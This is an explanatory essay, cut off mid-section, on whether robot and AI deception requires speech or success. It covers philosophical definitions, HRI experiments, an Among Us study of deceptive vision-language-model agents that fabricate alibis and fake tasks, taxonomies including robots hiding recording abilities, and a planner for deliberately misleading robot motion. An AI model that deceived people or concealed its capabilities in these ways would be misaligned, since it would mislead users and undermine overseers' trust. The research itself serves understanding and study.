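# Whether deception by robots and other artificial agents requires speech or success

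## The two questions and the terms they need

Artificial agents, meaning robots or programs that choose their actions based on their situation and a goal, can mislead people. Researchers in robotics, psychology, philosophy and AI safety study how they do so, whether they ever should, and how it affects the people misled. Some of these agents write or speak false sentences, while others have no voice and can only move. In *Deception in HRI and its Implications*, a systematic review of sixteen studies of human-robot interaction (HRI), Esposito, Rossi and Rossi report that scholars disagree about how to define deception, and that some apply the word to any robot that shows emotions or has human-like features, because people may take these for real.

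Two questions underlie much of the disagreement. Can an agent deceive without saying anything? Does an attempt to deceive count as deception if nobody is fooled?

### One robot, four versions

Suppose a robot looks after a parcel in a building with two storerooms. The parcel is in the north room, the robot's records place it there, and the robot's task is to keep strangers from finding it. A visitor asks where the parcel is. The robot might say, "The parcel is in the south room." Or it might say nothing, drive to the south room and park across the door, as a guard would. In either case, the visitor may conclude that the parcel is in the south room, or may see through the trick and walk north. For each of these four cases, we can ask whether the robot lied, whether it tried to deceive the visitor, and whether it deceived the visitor.

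| | The visitor comes to believe that the parcel is in the south room | The visitor does not believe it |
|---|---|---|
| The robot says that the parcel is in the south room | Lied: yes. Tried to deceive: yes. Deceived: yes. | Lied: yes. Tried to deceive: yes. Deceived: no. |
| The robot parks across the door of the south room | Lied: no. Tried to deceive: yes. Deceived: yes. | Lied: no. Tried to deceive: yes. Deceived: no. |

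These answers follow from the traditional definitions of lying and deceiving. They also assume that there are beliefs and intentions behind what the robot does, and people disagree about whose these could be. Esposito and colleagues hold that a robot "cannot technically deceive" and is only an instrument of deception, so the humans who develop it bear all the responsibility. Kneer (2021), however, argues in *Can a Robot Lie?* that a machine can hold information, represent it as true or false, and have goals. He is cautious about rich words like "believes", but he finds nothing that rules out a lying robot in principle. The table requires only that either the machine or an engineer intends to mislead the visitor.

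Kneer put almost exactly these three questions to 333 people in a vignette study, an experiment in which participants read a short story and answer questions about it. In the story, a hotel receptionist named Ken thinks that the manager is in her office and does not want company, so he tells a guest that the manager is not in the hotel. Some participants read that Ken was an experienced employee, others that he was an advanced robot. In half of the versions, the manager had in fact left the hotel, so Ken's statement was true without his knowing it. Most readers of those versions still judged that Ken had lied, whether he was a human or a robot, but fewer than one in five judged that he had actually deceived the guest. People evidently answer the questions separately, even about a single sentence. Ken speaks in every version, so the study covers only the top row of the table.

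### Lying and deceiving

James Edwin Mahon gives the traditional definition of lying in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008). A person lies when they make a statement they believe to be false, address it to someone else, and intend that person to believe it.

The list does not require the statement to be false. Mahon illustrates why with a story by Jean-Paul Sartre. Pablo Ibbieta, a prisoner in the Spanish Civil War, wants to mislead his guards about where his comrade Ramon Gris is hiding. He says that Gris is in the cemetery and, by bad luck, Gris is there. Ibbieta lied on the traditional definition, although what he said was true. The listener does not have to believe the statement either. A girl who falsely says that she got no homework today has lied even if her listener knows better, which is why both cells in the table's top row have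 "lied: yes".

Several philosophers would also drop the intention to deceive from the conditions for lying, as Fallis notes in *Lying and Deception* (2010). One of their examples is a guilty witness who says "I did not do it" against overwhelming evidence and expects nobody to believe him.

On the traditional definition, to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. Dictionaries define it more simply as causing someone to believe what is false, but that is too broad. By that definition, a white object that looks red under a coloured lamp would deceive the person looking at it. So would a woman who tells a friend about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, if the friend thinks she means C. S. Lewis. Many philosophers therefore use "deceive" only for what an agent does on purpose, and "mislead"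 for causing false beliefs whether or not it is on purpose.

This definition does not mention statements. Immanuel Kant gives the example of a man who packs a bag as though leaving on holiday, in order to catch a thief, and the robot parked across the wrong door does much the same thing. A person can also try to deceive with a true statement. In another of Mahon's examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She had a date with him the night before, but she replies, truthfully, that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. Mary has not lied, but she is trying to deceive John.

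The target of a deception is the person, animal or machine that the agent misleads or means to mislead. One can lie only to someone one believes is a person who can understand the statement, so Mahon says that one cannot lie to goldfish, dogs or robots. One can deceive anything that can have beliefs, which may include chimpanzees, dogs and infants. A delivery robot that transmits a false position to a competitor's robot has therefore not lied to it, and has deceived it only if the competitor's robot has something that counts as a belief.

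### Verbs that need a result

Some verbs, called success verbs, apply only if a certain result comes about. "Win" is a success verb, unlike "compete", because one cannot win without beating somebody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry follows Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949) in treating "deceive" as a success verb, but it does not treat "lie" as one. "The robot lied to the visitor, who didn't believe a word of it" is an ordinary sentence, but it seems to contradict itself if "deceived" replaces "lied to". This is why every entry in the right-hand column is "deceived: no". It also explains why Ibbieta did not deceive his guards about where Gris was, even though they believed him, since the belief they ended up with was true.

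The right-hand column contains attempted deception, which is behaviour aimed at causing a false belief, whether or not the belief results. Writers sometimes use the noun "deception" more loosely than the verb "deceive". In *Lying, Liars and Language*, Simpson (1992) holds that intentional deception occurs as soon as someone acts with the intention that another be in error, whether or not they succeed. Whether a failed attempt should be called deception is a separate dispute.

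Failure also comes in degrees, at least for lies. On Simpson's account, a liar openly presents himself as sincere and invites the other person to rely on that sincerity. In the parcel case, the lie succeeds fully if the visitor believes that the parcel is in the south room because the robot said so. It succeeds in part if the visitor thinks the robot is honest but mistaken, and looks in the north room anyway. If the visitor understands that the robot wants to pass for sincere but doesn't believe that it is, Simpson would say that the robot has only performed a lie. If the visitor never realizes that the robot is presenting anything as its sincere belief, the lie was only intended. The table puts the last three outcomes in one cell, so it does not separate the visitor who thinks the robot is honest but mistaken from the other two.

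### Speech and statement

The robot in the top row of the table talks, but its voice isn't what matters. Speech, in the everyday sense, is the sound of words coming from a mouth or a loudspeaker. A statement is the expression of a proposition by conventional signs, and a proposition is something that can be true or false, such as that the parcel is in the south room.

A conventional signal, such as the word "WOMEN" on a restroom door, gets its meaning from agreement or rule. A drawn figure in a triangular dress works by resemblance instead. A passer-by could also work out whose restroom it is by watching women go in and out, which takes only an understanding of cause and effect. Mahon borrows a definition of stating from the philosophers Chisholm and Feehan. In plain words, to state something is to produce an expression that standardly means that thing in some language, and to want the audience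 to realise that one is using it in the standard way.

People can make statements, and so can lie, without speaking. They can use American Sign Language, Morse code, smoke signals or semaphore, or nod in reply to a question. Keeping still can also be a statement if there is a prior understanding about what it means. In *People v. Meza* (1987), a Californian case that Mahon cites, a prospective juror stayed silent and did not raise his hand in response to questions. The court took this as a negative answer and found him guilty of perjury.

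The same goes for machines. In *Scammed By Robots* (2025), Heimann Saadon, Megidish and Erel had people bet chocolate coins on which of three face-down cards was the ace. Their adviser was a robot resembling a desk lamp, with no voice. It leaned towards the screen and then used a plastic arm to press one of three buttons, numbered to match the cards. Because the players knew what the numbers stood for and that the robot was there to advise them, pressing a button comes close to stating "the ace is there". *Scammed By Robots* describes the robot as giving its opinion on where the card was, and on that reading pressing a wrong button could be a lie. If the press meant only "pick this one", it would be advice rather than a statement. If the robot with the parcel had two lamps labelled NORTH and SOUTH, and lit the SOUTH lamp when the visitor asked, it would belong in the top row of the table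 too.

A sound can also mislead without expressing a proposition by convention. For example, the robot could play a recording of a barking dog from behind the south door, which might mislead the visitor very effectively. On the usual view, somebody who says "Hello", asks a question or gives an order also states nothing, despite using words.

Conventional signs that fall short of a statement are a harder case. By convention, a wedding ring means that its wearer is married, and a police uniform means that its wearer is an officer. Yet Mahon holds that an unmarried person who wears a wedding ring may deceive without making a statement, and so without lying. The same presumably applies to a security robot in police colours. Convention is therefore necessary for a statement but does not seem to be sufficient.

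The terms "act of speech" and "speech act" are easy to confuse. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts*, an act of speech is any uttering of meaningful words, whereas a speech act is, roughly, something one can do by saying that one is doing it. Asserting and promising are speech acts, but convincing is not. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Speech Acts* extend "utterance" to sign language and Morse code, so an agent can perform a speech act silently.

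Simpson goes further than most in allowing for lies without language. He thinks nods, winks and shrugs may be enough to lie if they make a belief public and openly invite trust in it, though he suspects that such lies depend on our having spoken ones. Others reject the statement condition and would call any deliberate attempt to create a false belief a lie.

### Where intention comes in

An observer can check a false statement against the robot's records, and can check for a false belief by asking the visitor. The case in the bottom right cell of the table involves neither. The observer sees only a robot standing by a door and a visitor who has learned nothing false from it, and the robot might be there because its battery ran out. If the behaviour is deceptive, that can only be because of what it was for. This could be somebody's intention, or perhaps a function, meaning the effect for which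 a designer, a learning process or natural selection picked the behaviour. People readily attribute intentions to robots. In the card game, the robot adviser was right nine times and then wrong in a last double-or-nothing round, in which the players lost everything. Of the 24 players, 18 talked about the robots' intentions when interviewed afterwards; 16 of them thought the adviser and a second robot, which dealt the cards, had tried to deceive them together, and 2 saw a simple mistake. The robots had no such plan, since an experimenter was operating them from outside the room. The interviews therefore show how people interpret a wrong signal, but not what in the machine, if anything, would make that interpretation correct.

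### Three kinds of inquiry

Philosophers mostly analyze the concept by proposing a definition and then looking for a counterexample. Simpson, for instance, takes from Chisholm and Feehan a case in which Alice tells Bruce that there are no police on the road. Both know that there are, and both know that Clive is listening. Alice means to deceive Clive, but on Simpson's account she has not lied to him, because she never invited his trust. One could construct the same case with two robots exchanging false messages within a person's hearing. This kind of analysis is good for finding distinctions, but it relies on the philosopher's own sense of what the words mean, which varies among philosophers.

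Psychologists and experimentally minded philosophers ask other people instead. Kneer's study does this, and the card-game interviews do it more loosely. Such studies can show how people apply "lie" and "deceive" to machines and whom they blame, but they cannot by themselves show that this usage is consistent, or that it suits a machine whose inner workings those people know nothing about.

People who build and test AI systems need a working definition that lets two observers give the same behaviour the same label. In *Lies We Can See*, Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026) placed agents driven by vision-language models (AI models that process images as well as text) in a version of the game *Among Us*, in which two hidden "imposters" try to eliminate six "crewmates" without being found out. Players can act but not chat in one phase, and talk but not move in the other. From 48 game logs, two of the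 researchers drew up 23 labels for deceptive behaviour, 11 of them non-verbal, such as pretending to carry out a task, and 12 verbal, such as making up an alibi. The human annotators agreed well (a kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). To judge physical actions, they had a private line in which the imposter agent gave the intent behind its move, so the labelling still drew on intention. Their agreement makes the labels usable, but it doesn't settle whether the labelled behaviour is deception. One non-verbal label, for example, covers running away after a kill, and anyone who holds to the traditional definition would first want to know what false belief the running was meant to cause.

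## Whether deceiving requires a statement

The usual argument that an agent can deceive without saying anything follows from the traditional definitions, and it has four steps.

1. To lie, one must make a statement.
2. To deceive, one need only cause a false belief intentionally, by whatever means.
3. Things that state nothing, such as tracks, pictures and costumes, can cause false beliefs, and an agent can arrange them for that purpose.
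4. So an agent can deceive without making a statement, and when it does, it has not lied.

Premises 2 and 3 are enough to show that deceiving needs no statement, so anyone who rejects that conclusion has to dispute one of them. Premise 1 adds only that the wordless deceiver isn't a liar.

Premise 2 is slightly too broad. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mahon discusses a case in which Andrew makes Ben believe that there are vampires in England by operating on his brain. Andrew causes the false belief on purpose, but he doesn't seem to have deceived Ben. If Andrew instead convinces Ben by writing a book that purports to prove they exist, he has deceived him. Several philosophers therefore add that the deceiver must produce evidence and that the target must form the belief because of it. This matters for machines because one program can sometimes write directly into another's memory.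 A robot that breaks into a rival's software and overwrites the stored location of a parcel has tampered with the rival rather than deceived it. Leaving a false trail for the rival's camera to pick up would be a better candidate for deception. But evidence doesn't have to be a statement, so the conclusion still holds.

Kant's thief would stop concluding that the owner of the packed bag is leaving if he learned that the owner had packed it for him to see. By contrast, the philosopher Paul Faulkner, whom Mahon cites, defines telling someone something as intending them to believe it because they recognise that intention. This difference counts against the objection to premise 3 that the bag in effect "says" that its owner is leaving, so that wordless deception is really a disguised statement. A visitor who hears a robot say "The parcel is in the south room" is supposed to notice that the robot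 means to inform him. If the robot instead parks across the south door, he is supposed to think that it is guarding the door, and he would be less convinced if he suspected that it had parked there to tell him something.

### Three kinds of sign

Mahon uses the example of a restroom door to distinguish natural signs, signs that work by resemblance, and conventional signs. People deceive with all three, and robots can too.

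Cause and effect connect a natural sign to what it indicates. People usually pack bags because they are about to travel, and limp because they are hurt, so a packed bag or a faked limp can mislead without words. Quiet Babylon's *Your Lying Cheating Robot Heart* describes a similar case from Georgia Tech, in which a hiding robot knocked over markers to mislead a robot that was looking for it. Such markers ordinarily fall because something has driven past. In *Robot Deception and Squirrel Behavior*, Shim and Arkin modelled another wordless method on how squirrels protect their food stores, and tested it in simulation.

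A sign that works by resemblance only has to look like the thing it stands for, without any rule linking the two. Mahon's example is a person who posts a smiley face about a news item that makes them unhappy. The robot with the parcel could similarly leave an empty box of the same size in the window of the south room.

A wedding ring worn by someone unmarried is a conventional sign. A robot could similarly fit itself with the flashing orange beacon of a maintenance vehicle so that people would let it through. The ring is the least secure of the three cases, because wearing it might count as making a statement. Mahon claims only that if the wearer makes no statement, she cannot be lying. The reason for denying that the packed bag is a statement doesn't apply to the ring, because someone who realises that she wears it to inform people will still conclude that she is married. The best reason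 to deny that the ring is a statement is probably that it isn't an expression in a language, which Chisholm and Feehan's definition of stating requires. A philosopher with a looser idea of language could disagree. Premise 3 doesn't depend on this example, since the packed bag and the empty box are enough to support it.

Even words can mislead without stating anything. If the robot shouts "Keep away from the south room!", the visitor will probably draw the intended conclusion about what is in it. An order is not a statement, so a robot can deceive by speaking without lying.

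### Nods, silences, lamps and buttons

Chisholm and Feehan's definition gives two tests for borderline cases: whether the signal standardly expresses a proposition, and whether the agent wants the audience to recognise that use.

A robot's nod in answer to the visitor's question meets both conditions, so it can be a lie. If the robot is only nodding in time to music, the movement expresses no proposition.

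Silence can count as a statement only if there is a prior understanding of what it means. In *People v. Meza*, the juror's silence counted because the Californian evidence code extended "statement" to nonverbal conduct that a person intends as a substitute for words. The intent requirement would exclude a juror who hadn't heard the question. Suppose a warehouse has agreed with its staff that a robot will beep to report that someone has entered the north room, and stay silent to report that nobody has. Deliberate silence after a break-in could then be a lie, whereas without the agreement the robot would only have failed to mention the break-in.

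Whether an indicator lamp can be used to lie depends on what controls it. Suppose a robot has a red lamp beside its camera. If the lamp and the camera share a circuit, the lamp lights up because the camera is running, which makes it a natural sign, as smoke is of fire. An engineer who cuts the wire to the lamp in order to film in secret deceives people with false evidence, without making a statement. But if software switches the lamp on and off to inform people, and people know this, a dark lamp amounts to the statement "the camera is off", which can be a lie. A bystander couldn't tell these two lamps apart, so people who are deceived by a signal can't always tell whether it was a false statement or false evidence.

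Pressing a button can be a statement if it answers a question. Mahon accepts that one can lie to people through a bank's cash machine by keying in false answers. Pressing the button for the fourth floor in a lift answers no question and states nothing, even if someone does it to mislead a pursuer about where they are going. The robot adviser's button presses in the card game fall somewhere between these two cases.

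### If every deception were a lie

Some writers define lying broadly enough to include deception without a statement. Among the definitions Mahon collects, Smith's (2004) covers any behaviour whose function is to give others false information or deprive them of true information. Vrij's (2000) covers any deliberate attempt, without forewarning, to create a belief that the communicator considers untrue, and Ekman's (1985) includes withholding information in order to deceive. Under all three definitions, the robot parked across the wrong door could be lying.

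This objection attacks premise 1 but leaves the main conclusion intact, because if parking across a door can be a lie, then neither lying nor deceiving requires a statement. However, merging lying with deceiving removes a distinction that many philosophers think is worth having. For Chisholm and Feehan, lying differs from other deception because it is "essentially a breach of faith". The liar asks the listener to take his word for something, which the robot at the door does not do.

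In *Can a Question Be a Lie?*, Viebahn, Wiegmann and colleagues (2021) found that people judge some questions to be lies, although a question is not a statement on the traditional account. They found the same for some orders and exclamations that take for granted something the speaker believes to be false. An example would be "Bring me the parcel from the south room", said by someone who believes there is no parcel there. Participants still judged such utterances to be lies when they could call them misleading or deceiving instead, and they judged cases of misleading or deceptive behaviour differently.

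Wiegmann, Willemsen and Meibauer (2022), in *Lying, Deceptive Implicatures, and Commitment*, gave 400 participants fourteen stories in which a speaker conveys a falsehood without stating it, as Mary did when she told John about Valentino's illness. Participants judged that the speaker lied in ten of the fourteen. They were more inclined to call it a lie the more the speaker seemed committed to the truth of what he conveyed.

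These results are a problem for the traditional statement condition, since people seem to call some things lies even though the speaker never stated them. But they don't support the merger either. If people are responding to commitment, the robot parked across the door should not count as a liar, because it has not committed itself to anything. This is an extrapolation, since the stories were about people and what they said.

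### Keeping someone ignorant

In the examples so far, the target has always ended up with a false belief. But the robot could instead lock both storerooms and refuse to answer questions. The visitor would leave without any idea where the parcel was. Has the robot deceived him?

Chisholm and Feehan's account would allow for deception without a statement. They distinguish positive deception, in which the target gains or keeps a false belief, from negative deception, in which the target loses a true belief or fails to gain one. Mahon illustrates negative deception with someone who hides a section of the newspaper so that another person won't learn about an earthquake abroad. Distracting a forgetful person so that they permanently forget something is another example. Chisholm and Feehan also think that one can deceive by omission, by letting any of these things happen. One might let a colleague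 believe a news story that the chief executive resigned for health reasons, knowing that the company forced him out, or let a child go on believing in Santa Claus.

The reply is that being ignorant is different from being mistaken. Not knowing the capital of Estonia, for example, is different from thinking it is Riga. In the film *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, a company erases its clients' memories of past relationships. This makes them ignorant, but it seems odd to say that it alone deceives them. Even Chisholm and Feehan concede that Augustine and Aquinas did not describe hiding the truth as deception.

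The reply seems right about the locked storerooms, but in practice concealment often produces a false belief as well. If the robot throws a tarpaulin over the parcel, and the visitor looks into the north room and sees only an apparent heap of building materials, he will conclude that the parcel isn't there. The robot has then caused a false belief without making a statement. Camouflage works the same way whenever an observer who sees nothing concludes that nothing is there. To tell whether an agent that hid something also deceived someone, we therefore need to know what the target concluded from not finding it.

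Omission is more difficult because the agent may do nothing. Suppose the visitor arrives already convinced that the parcel is in the south room, and the robot lets him walk there. On the traditional definition, the robot has not deceived him, since it didn't cause his belief. If it switches off the light in the north room so that he won't glance in and correct himself, it has acted to preserve his false belief. Many philosophers would extend the definition to cover that. Neither version is a lie, because the robot states nothing.

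### Two taxonomies of robot deception

*A Taxonomy of Robot Deception and its Benefits in HRI* (Shim, 2013) divides robot deception into eight types, none of which requires words. Researchers had not yet proposed any basic definitions of robot deception when Shim developed the taxonomy with the roboticist Ronald Arkin. According to Esposito and colleagues, it sorts cases by target (human or not), goal (the robot's own benefit or somebody else's) and method (physical or behavioural). Physical deception works through the robot's body, as when a robot takes on the colour of the floor. Behavioural deception works through what the robot does, which may or may not include speaking.

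In *Robot Deception*, Shim also divides methods of deceiving into omission and commission, a distinction borrowed from Bell and Whaley. A robot that normally points visitors to the right door might not point (omission), or it might point to the wrong door (commission). Pointing to the wrong door is clearly an attempt to cause a false belief. Not pointing raises the problem of the locked storerooms again, and anyone who accepts the reply about ignorance would count it as deception only if the visitor drew a false conclusion from it. Esposito and colleagues likewise treat the deliberate absence of gestures and facial expressions as a way to hide the truth. On this point, roboticists use "deception" more broadly than the traditional definition allows.

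In *Robot Betrayal*, Danaher classifies robot deception by what the misleading signal is about. In external state deception, the signal is about the world outside the robot. In superficial state deception, the robot suggests that it has a capacity or inner state that it lacks. In hidden state deception, the robot uses a signal to conceal a capacity or inner state that it has. A robot can deceive in any of these ways with or without making a statement.

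| | With a statement | Without a statement |
|---|---|---|
| External state | The robot says that the parcel is in the south room. | It parks across the door of the south room. |
| Superficial state | A robot without a camera says "I can see you." | It turns a pair of painted eyes towards the visitor. |
| Hidden state | A robot that is recording says "I'm not recording." | It looks away while a concealed camera keeps recording. |

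The robot that looks away comes from Kaminski and colleagues, legal scholars and roboticists who worried about human-like features that hide inhuman abilities. Danaher uses it to criticize Isaac and Bridewell's account, which ties robot deception to language more closely than the others do. For them, a robot deceives when something it says violates the norms of the conversation and serves an ulterior purpose. Danaher objects that this leaves out misleading looks and movements, though he allows that "speech act" might be stretched to cover them. His own definition keeps the violated expectation and the ulterior purpose, but the signal can be speech, behaviour or appearance. Because it still requires a signal, a robot with an undisclosed microphone that does nothing to draw attention away from it would not obviously count. This is close to the verdict on the locked storerooms.

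Danaher also doubts that most superficial state deception is deception at all. He argues that we can't look into anyone's mind, so outward behaviour is our best evidence of what another being feels or can do. If a robot consistently acts as though it cares for someone, that person is justified in treating the care as real. The painted eyes fail this test, since they don't follow anyone around the room and the robot can't describe what anyone is wearing. Sætra, as reported by Esposito and colleagues, replies that people infer hidden states from superficial ones, so the two types of deception can't be separated so neatly. The two disagree about what counts as a false impression of a robot, but both take for granted that a robot can create one without words.

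### Whether a lie is worse

The distinction between lying and other deception might still matter morally. Augustine, Aquinas and Kant all thought lying was worse than misleading someone in other ways, and many philosophers still think so. Others, including Bernard Williams and Jennifer Saul, think the method makes no moral difference. In *The Deceiving Game*, Cohen and Zultan (2021) tried to bring evidence to this debate by paying people according to how well they did in a game that rewarded deception.

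A computer secretly picks one of two urns. The blue urn holds three blue balls and two orange ones, and the orange urn holds two blue and three orange. An investor has 100 points and decides how many to put into a project that pays off only if the computer picked the blue urn. A consultant, whose pay equals the amount invested, sees three balls from the chosen urn, always including at least one of each colour. The chance that the urn is blue is two-thirds if two of these balls are blue and one-third if two are orange. The consultant then sends the investor one of two signals. The honest signal costs the consultant money when two of the balls are orange.

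The signals differed by condition. Some consultants had to choose between "I saw two blue balls" and "I saw two orange balls", so misleading the investor meant lying. Others chose between "I saw blue" and "I saw orange", which were both always true, though "I saw blue" suggests a blue majority. A third group could not send words, but could choose whether to place a small bet on the blue urn, knowing that the investor would see their choice. Such a bet is a natural sign, since people normally bet on what they think is likely.

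The first experiment involved 139 economics students in a classroom in Israel. The table shows the share of consultants who chose the misleading signal after seeing two orange balls, and how much more investors staked on average after the encouraging signal than after the discouraging one.

| Method | Consultants who misled | Extra points staked |
|---|---|---|
| Lie | 31 of 48 (64.6%) | 30.5 |
| Misleading truth | 24 of 47 (51.1%) | 39.3 |
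| Bet without words | 25 of 44 (56.8%) | 30.7 |

The first row has the highest share of misleading consultants, though it should have the lowest if people were especially reluctant to lie. The differences between the three groups were not statistically significant, but the data rule out, at the usual 95 percent level, that lying was less common than the other two methods combined by 6.3 percentage points or more. A laboratory version with 168 new participants, who each played ten rounds in each role, produced similar results. Wordless deception was somewhat rarer there, but not significantly so, and Cohen and Zultan suggest that this may be because it meant giving up points. A consultant who bet five points to win ten after seeing two orange balls would lose about 1.7 points on average.

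Cohen and Zultan argue that defenders of the traditional view rely on factual assumptions, which an experiment can test. They don't claim that a practice is acceptable because people engage in it. One common reason for thinking lies are worse is that people trust assertions more, so a lie betrays more trust. In the game, investors relied on a bet about as much as on an assertion. Another reason is that lying takes more shamelessness. If that were true, people should have been less willing to lie, but they weren't.

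This weakens those two reasons, at least for anonymous players in an abstract game, but it does less to weaken the idea of a breach of faith. The amount an investor stakes measures how far he relies on a signal, not whether the consultant asked him to rely on it. Cohen and Zultan answer that the stake reflects every sort of trust, and that the wrong is exploiting the vulnerability that comes with trust. But a defender of the traditional view could accept that two victims were equally vulnerable and still think the one given a false assurance has an extra complaint. Cohen and Zultan say they have not refuted that view.

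Evidence also suggests that people care about the difference when they can choose how to mislead. The working paper *Deceptive Communication* gives the example of Bill Clinton, who said "there is no improper relationship" about an affair that was already over, and later explained that he hadn't wanted to lie. People who pick their words this carefully seem to find a lie worse than a misleading truth. Cohen and Zultan gave each consultant only one way to mislead, so that the appeal of one method would not affect the use of another. Their game therefore could not detect a preference like Clinton's.

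## How a robot misleads by moving

Movement can mislead much as the bets in Cohen and Zultan's game do. People and most machines take a fairly direct route to their destination, so an observer can usually guess it before they arrive. A robot that can predict the observer's guess can choose a route that leads the observer to guess wrong.

Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa developed a way to plan deceptive robot paths in *An Analysis of Deceptive Robot Motion* (2014) and added experiments on repeated deception in *Deceptive robot motion* (2015). They define deceptive motion as motion that "tricks the observer" into believing that the robot is not heading for its actual goal. Read literally, this definition requires the observer to be fooled. But they also call a path deceptive before anyone has seen it, if a mathematical model predicts that an observer would be misled. Real observers may respond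 differently, so it matters whether a study relies on the model's predictions or on their answers.

### How the observer guesses the goal

Suppose two bottles stand on a table and a robot arm starts to reach for one of them. The observer doesn't know which bottle the robot wants, but expects it to move efficiently. As the arm moves, the observer asks how sensible the path so far would be if the robot wanted the left bottle, and how sensible if it wanted the right one. Dragan and colleagues turn this into a formula for the probability that the observer gives to each goal:

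$$P(G \mid \xi_{S\to Q}) = \frac{1}{Z}\;\frac{\exp\left(-C[\xi_{S\to Q}] - V_G(Q)\right)}{\exp\left(-V_G(S)\right)}\;P(G)$$

- $G$ is one of the candidate goals, $S$ is where the robot started, and $Q$ is where it is now.
- $\xi_{S\to Q}$ is the path the robot has taken from $S$ to $Q$.
- $C$ is the cost of a path, measured in whatever the observer expects the robot to economise on, such as distance.
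- $V_G(Q)$ is the lowest possible cost of getting from $Q$ to $G$, and $V_G(S)$ is the lowest possible cost of getting there from the start.
- $P(G)$ is how likely the observer thought $G$ was before the robot moved.
- $Z$ is whatever number makes the probabilities of all the goals add up to 1.

The fraction in the middle compares the cost of reaching $G$ by way of the path so far with the cost of going there directly. It is 1 if the path so far is a perfectly efficient start towards $G$, and each unit of extra cost multiplies it by about 0.37.

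For example, suppose the cost is distance. A robot starts at (0, 0). Its true goal, A, is at (3, 4), and a decoy, B, is at (5, 0), both 5 units from the start. The robot has driven 3 units straight towards B and is now at (3, 0), 4 units from A and 2 from B.

If the robot is going to A, its trip will be 3 + 4 = 7 units, which is 2 more than necessary, so the fraction for A is exp(−2), or about 0.135. If it is going to B, its trip will be 3 + 2 = 5 units, the shortest possible, so the fraction for B is 1. An observer who initially thought both goals equally likely will now give B a probability of 1 / (1 + 0.135), or about 88%.

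The same calculation works for other positions the robot might have reached.

| Robot's position | Wasted distance if going to A | Wasted distance if going to B | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.8, 2.4), on the straight line to A | 0 | 2 | 12% |
| (2, 1), equally far from both goals | 0.40 | 0.40 | 50% |
| (3, 0), on the straight line to B | 2 | 0 | 88% |
| (3, −1), on the far side of that line | 3.16 | 0.40 | 94% |

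The last row shows why exaggerating the pretence can make it more effective. At (3, −1) the robot is slightly off the best route to B but much further off any sensible route to A, so the observer is more confident that it is heading for B than if it had driven straight towards B.

### How the robot picks a path

The robot has to end up at its actual goal, but it can choose how to get there. Dragan and colleagues have it look for the path that keeps the probability of the actual goal as low as possible, added up over the whole trip:

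$$\min_{\xi}\int P(G_{\text{actual}} \mid \xi_{S\to\xi(t)})\,dt$$

Here $\xi(t)$ is the robot's position at time $t$. The computer starts with the ordinary, direct path and repeatedly bends it a little in the direction that most reduces the total, while a penalty keeps the path away from obstacles. It stops when small changes no longer help, so it may miss a very different route that would be better. The method also favours smooth curves, which rules out some abrupt turns that might fool people. For the cost, Dragan and colleagues use the square of the robot's speed, added up over time, because earlier work had found that this fits how people expect a robot to move.

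Deception makes the trip longer. In the example, the direct route to A is 5 units long and the route through (3, 0) is 7.

The modelled observer also judges the robot's path only by its starting point and current position. The cost of the path so far is the same whichever goal the robot is heading for, so it cancels out when $Z$ rescales the probabilities. A robot that has just circled the decoy three times therefore looks the same to this observer as one that drove straight to the same spot, though a person might well see a difference.

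### Kinds of deceptive path

Before building the model, Dragan and colleagues asked six untrained people and a professional animator to draw paths that would hide which of two goals a disc on a screen was heading for. When first asked to draw the path the disc would normally take, all six untrained participants drew a straight line, which supports the assumption that observers expect efficiency. Their deceptive paths were mostly of four kinds.

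| Path | What the robot does | Share of drawings | What the planner aims for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exaggerating | Heads for the decoy, often overdoing it, then turns to the actual goal | 67% | The highest probability for the decoy throughout |
| Switching | Seems to head for one goal, then the other, and so on | 14% | A high probability for each goal in turn |
| Direct to the decoy | Drives normally to the decoy, then to the actual goal | 7% | No objective of its own |
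| Ambiguous | Keeps between the goals until late | 5% | The smallest difference between the two goals' probabilities |

The animator's favourite was a variation on exaggerating, in which the disc first moved sideways to line up with the decoy. Some participants also wanted to use timing, by having the disc dart to its goal at the end, before anyone could react, or move slowly to look undecided.

Dragan and colleagues relate these paths to Whaley's theory of human deception, which separates showing something false from hiding something true. The exaggerated path shows a false goal, while the ambiguous path only hides the true one. If the ambiguous path works exactly as planned, the observer judges the two goals equally likely and, as with the locked storerooms, forms no false belief about where the robot is going. Dragan and colleagues count hiding information as deception, but without such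 a false belief, the ambiguous path does not clearly satisfy their own definition of deceptive motion.

### Whether people were fooled

To test whether the paths misled people, Dragan and colleagues showed videos of the moving disc to 234 participants recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant watched one video, which stopped early, midway or late in the trip, and then said which goal the disc was heading for and how sure they were. The disc followed the direct path, the planner's exaggerating path, the animator's path, or a path drawn by one of the untrained participants in which the disc "hovered" around the decoy before leaving.

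All three deceptive paths fooled significantly more people than the direct one. The planner's path did about as well as the animator's, but towards the end 65% of viewers named the right goal. The hovering path was the most convincing at that stage. The model could not have predicted this from the hovering itself, since it uses only the robot's starting point and current position. Dragan and colleagues say they would like to model circling and pausing in future.

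Another experiment, with 313 participants, compared the exaggerating, ambiguous and switching paths at six stopping points. The exaggerating path fooled the most people and the switching path the fewest. The model correctly predicted that exaggerating would do best, but it underestimated how often people would be wrong about the exaggerating and ambiguous paths, and overestimated it for the switching path. The ambiguous path was meant to leave people unsure of the goal, and many were. But a surprising number were very confident that the disc was "clearly" heading for one of the goals, when it was moving straight up the middle. The path therefore gave some people a false belief, and presumably gave others a true one.

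The method also works for a robot arm with seven joints. Among 120 participants who saw the arm reach for one of two bottles, the deceptive movement fooled significantly more people than the ordinary one. Those it fooled tended to reason much as the model describes, saying, for instance, that the arm's first movement would be inefficient if it were reaching for the other bottle. A few guessed correctly from the start, but for bad reasons. One misunderstood how the arm's joints worked and thought it was moving forward so that it could swing round. The robot moved exactly as planned, but if deceiving requires a false belief about the goal, it did not deceive this person.

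### Whether people thought it was deliberate

Dragan and colleagues next had twelve people play a game against the robot. Each player had to work out which of two bottles the robot was reaching for and grab it first. The robot moved normally in two practice rounds and deceptively in the third.

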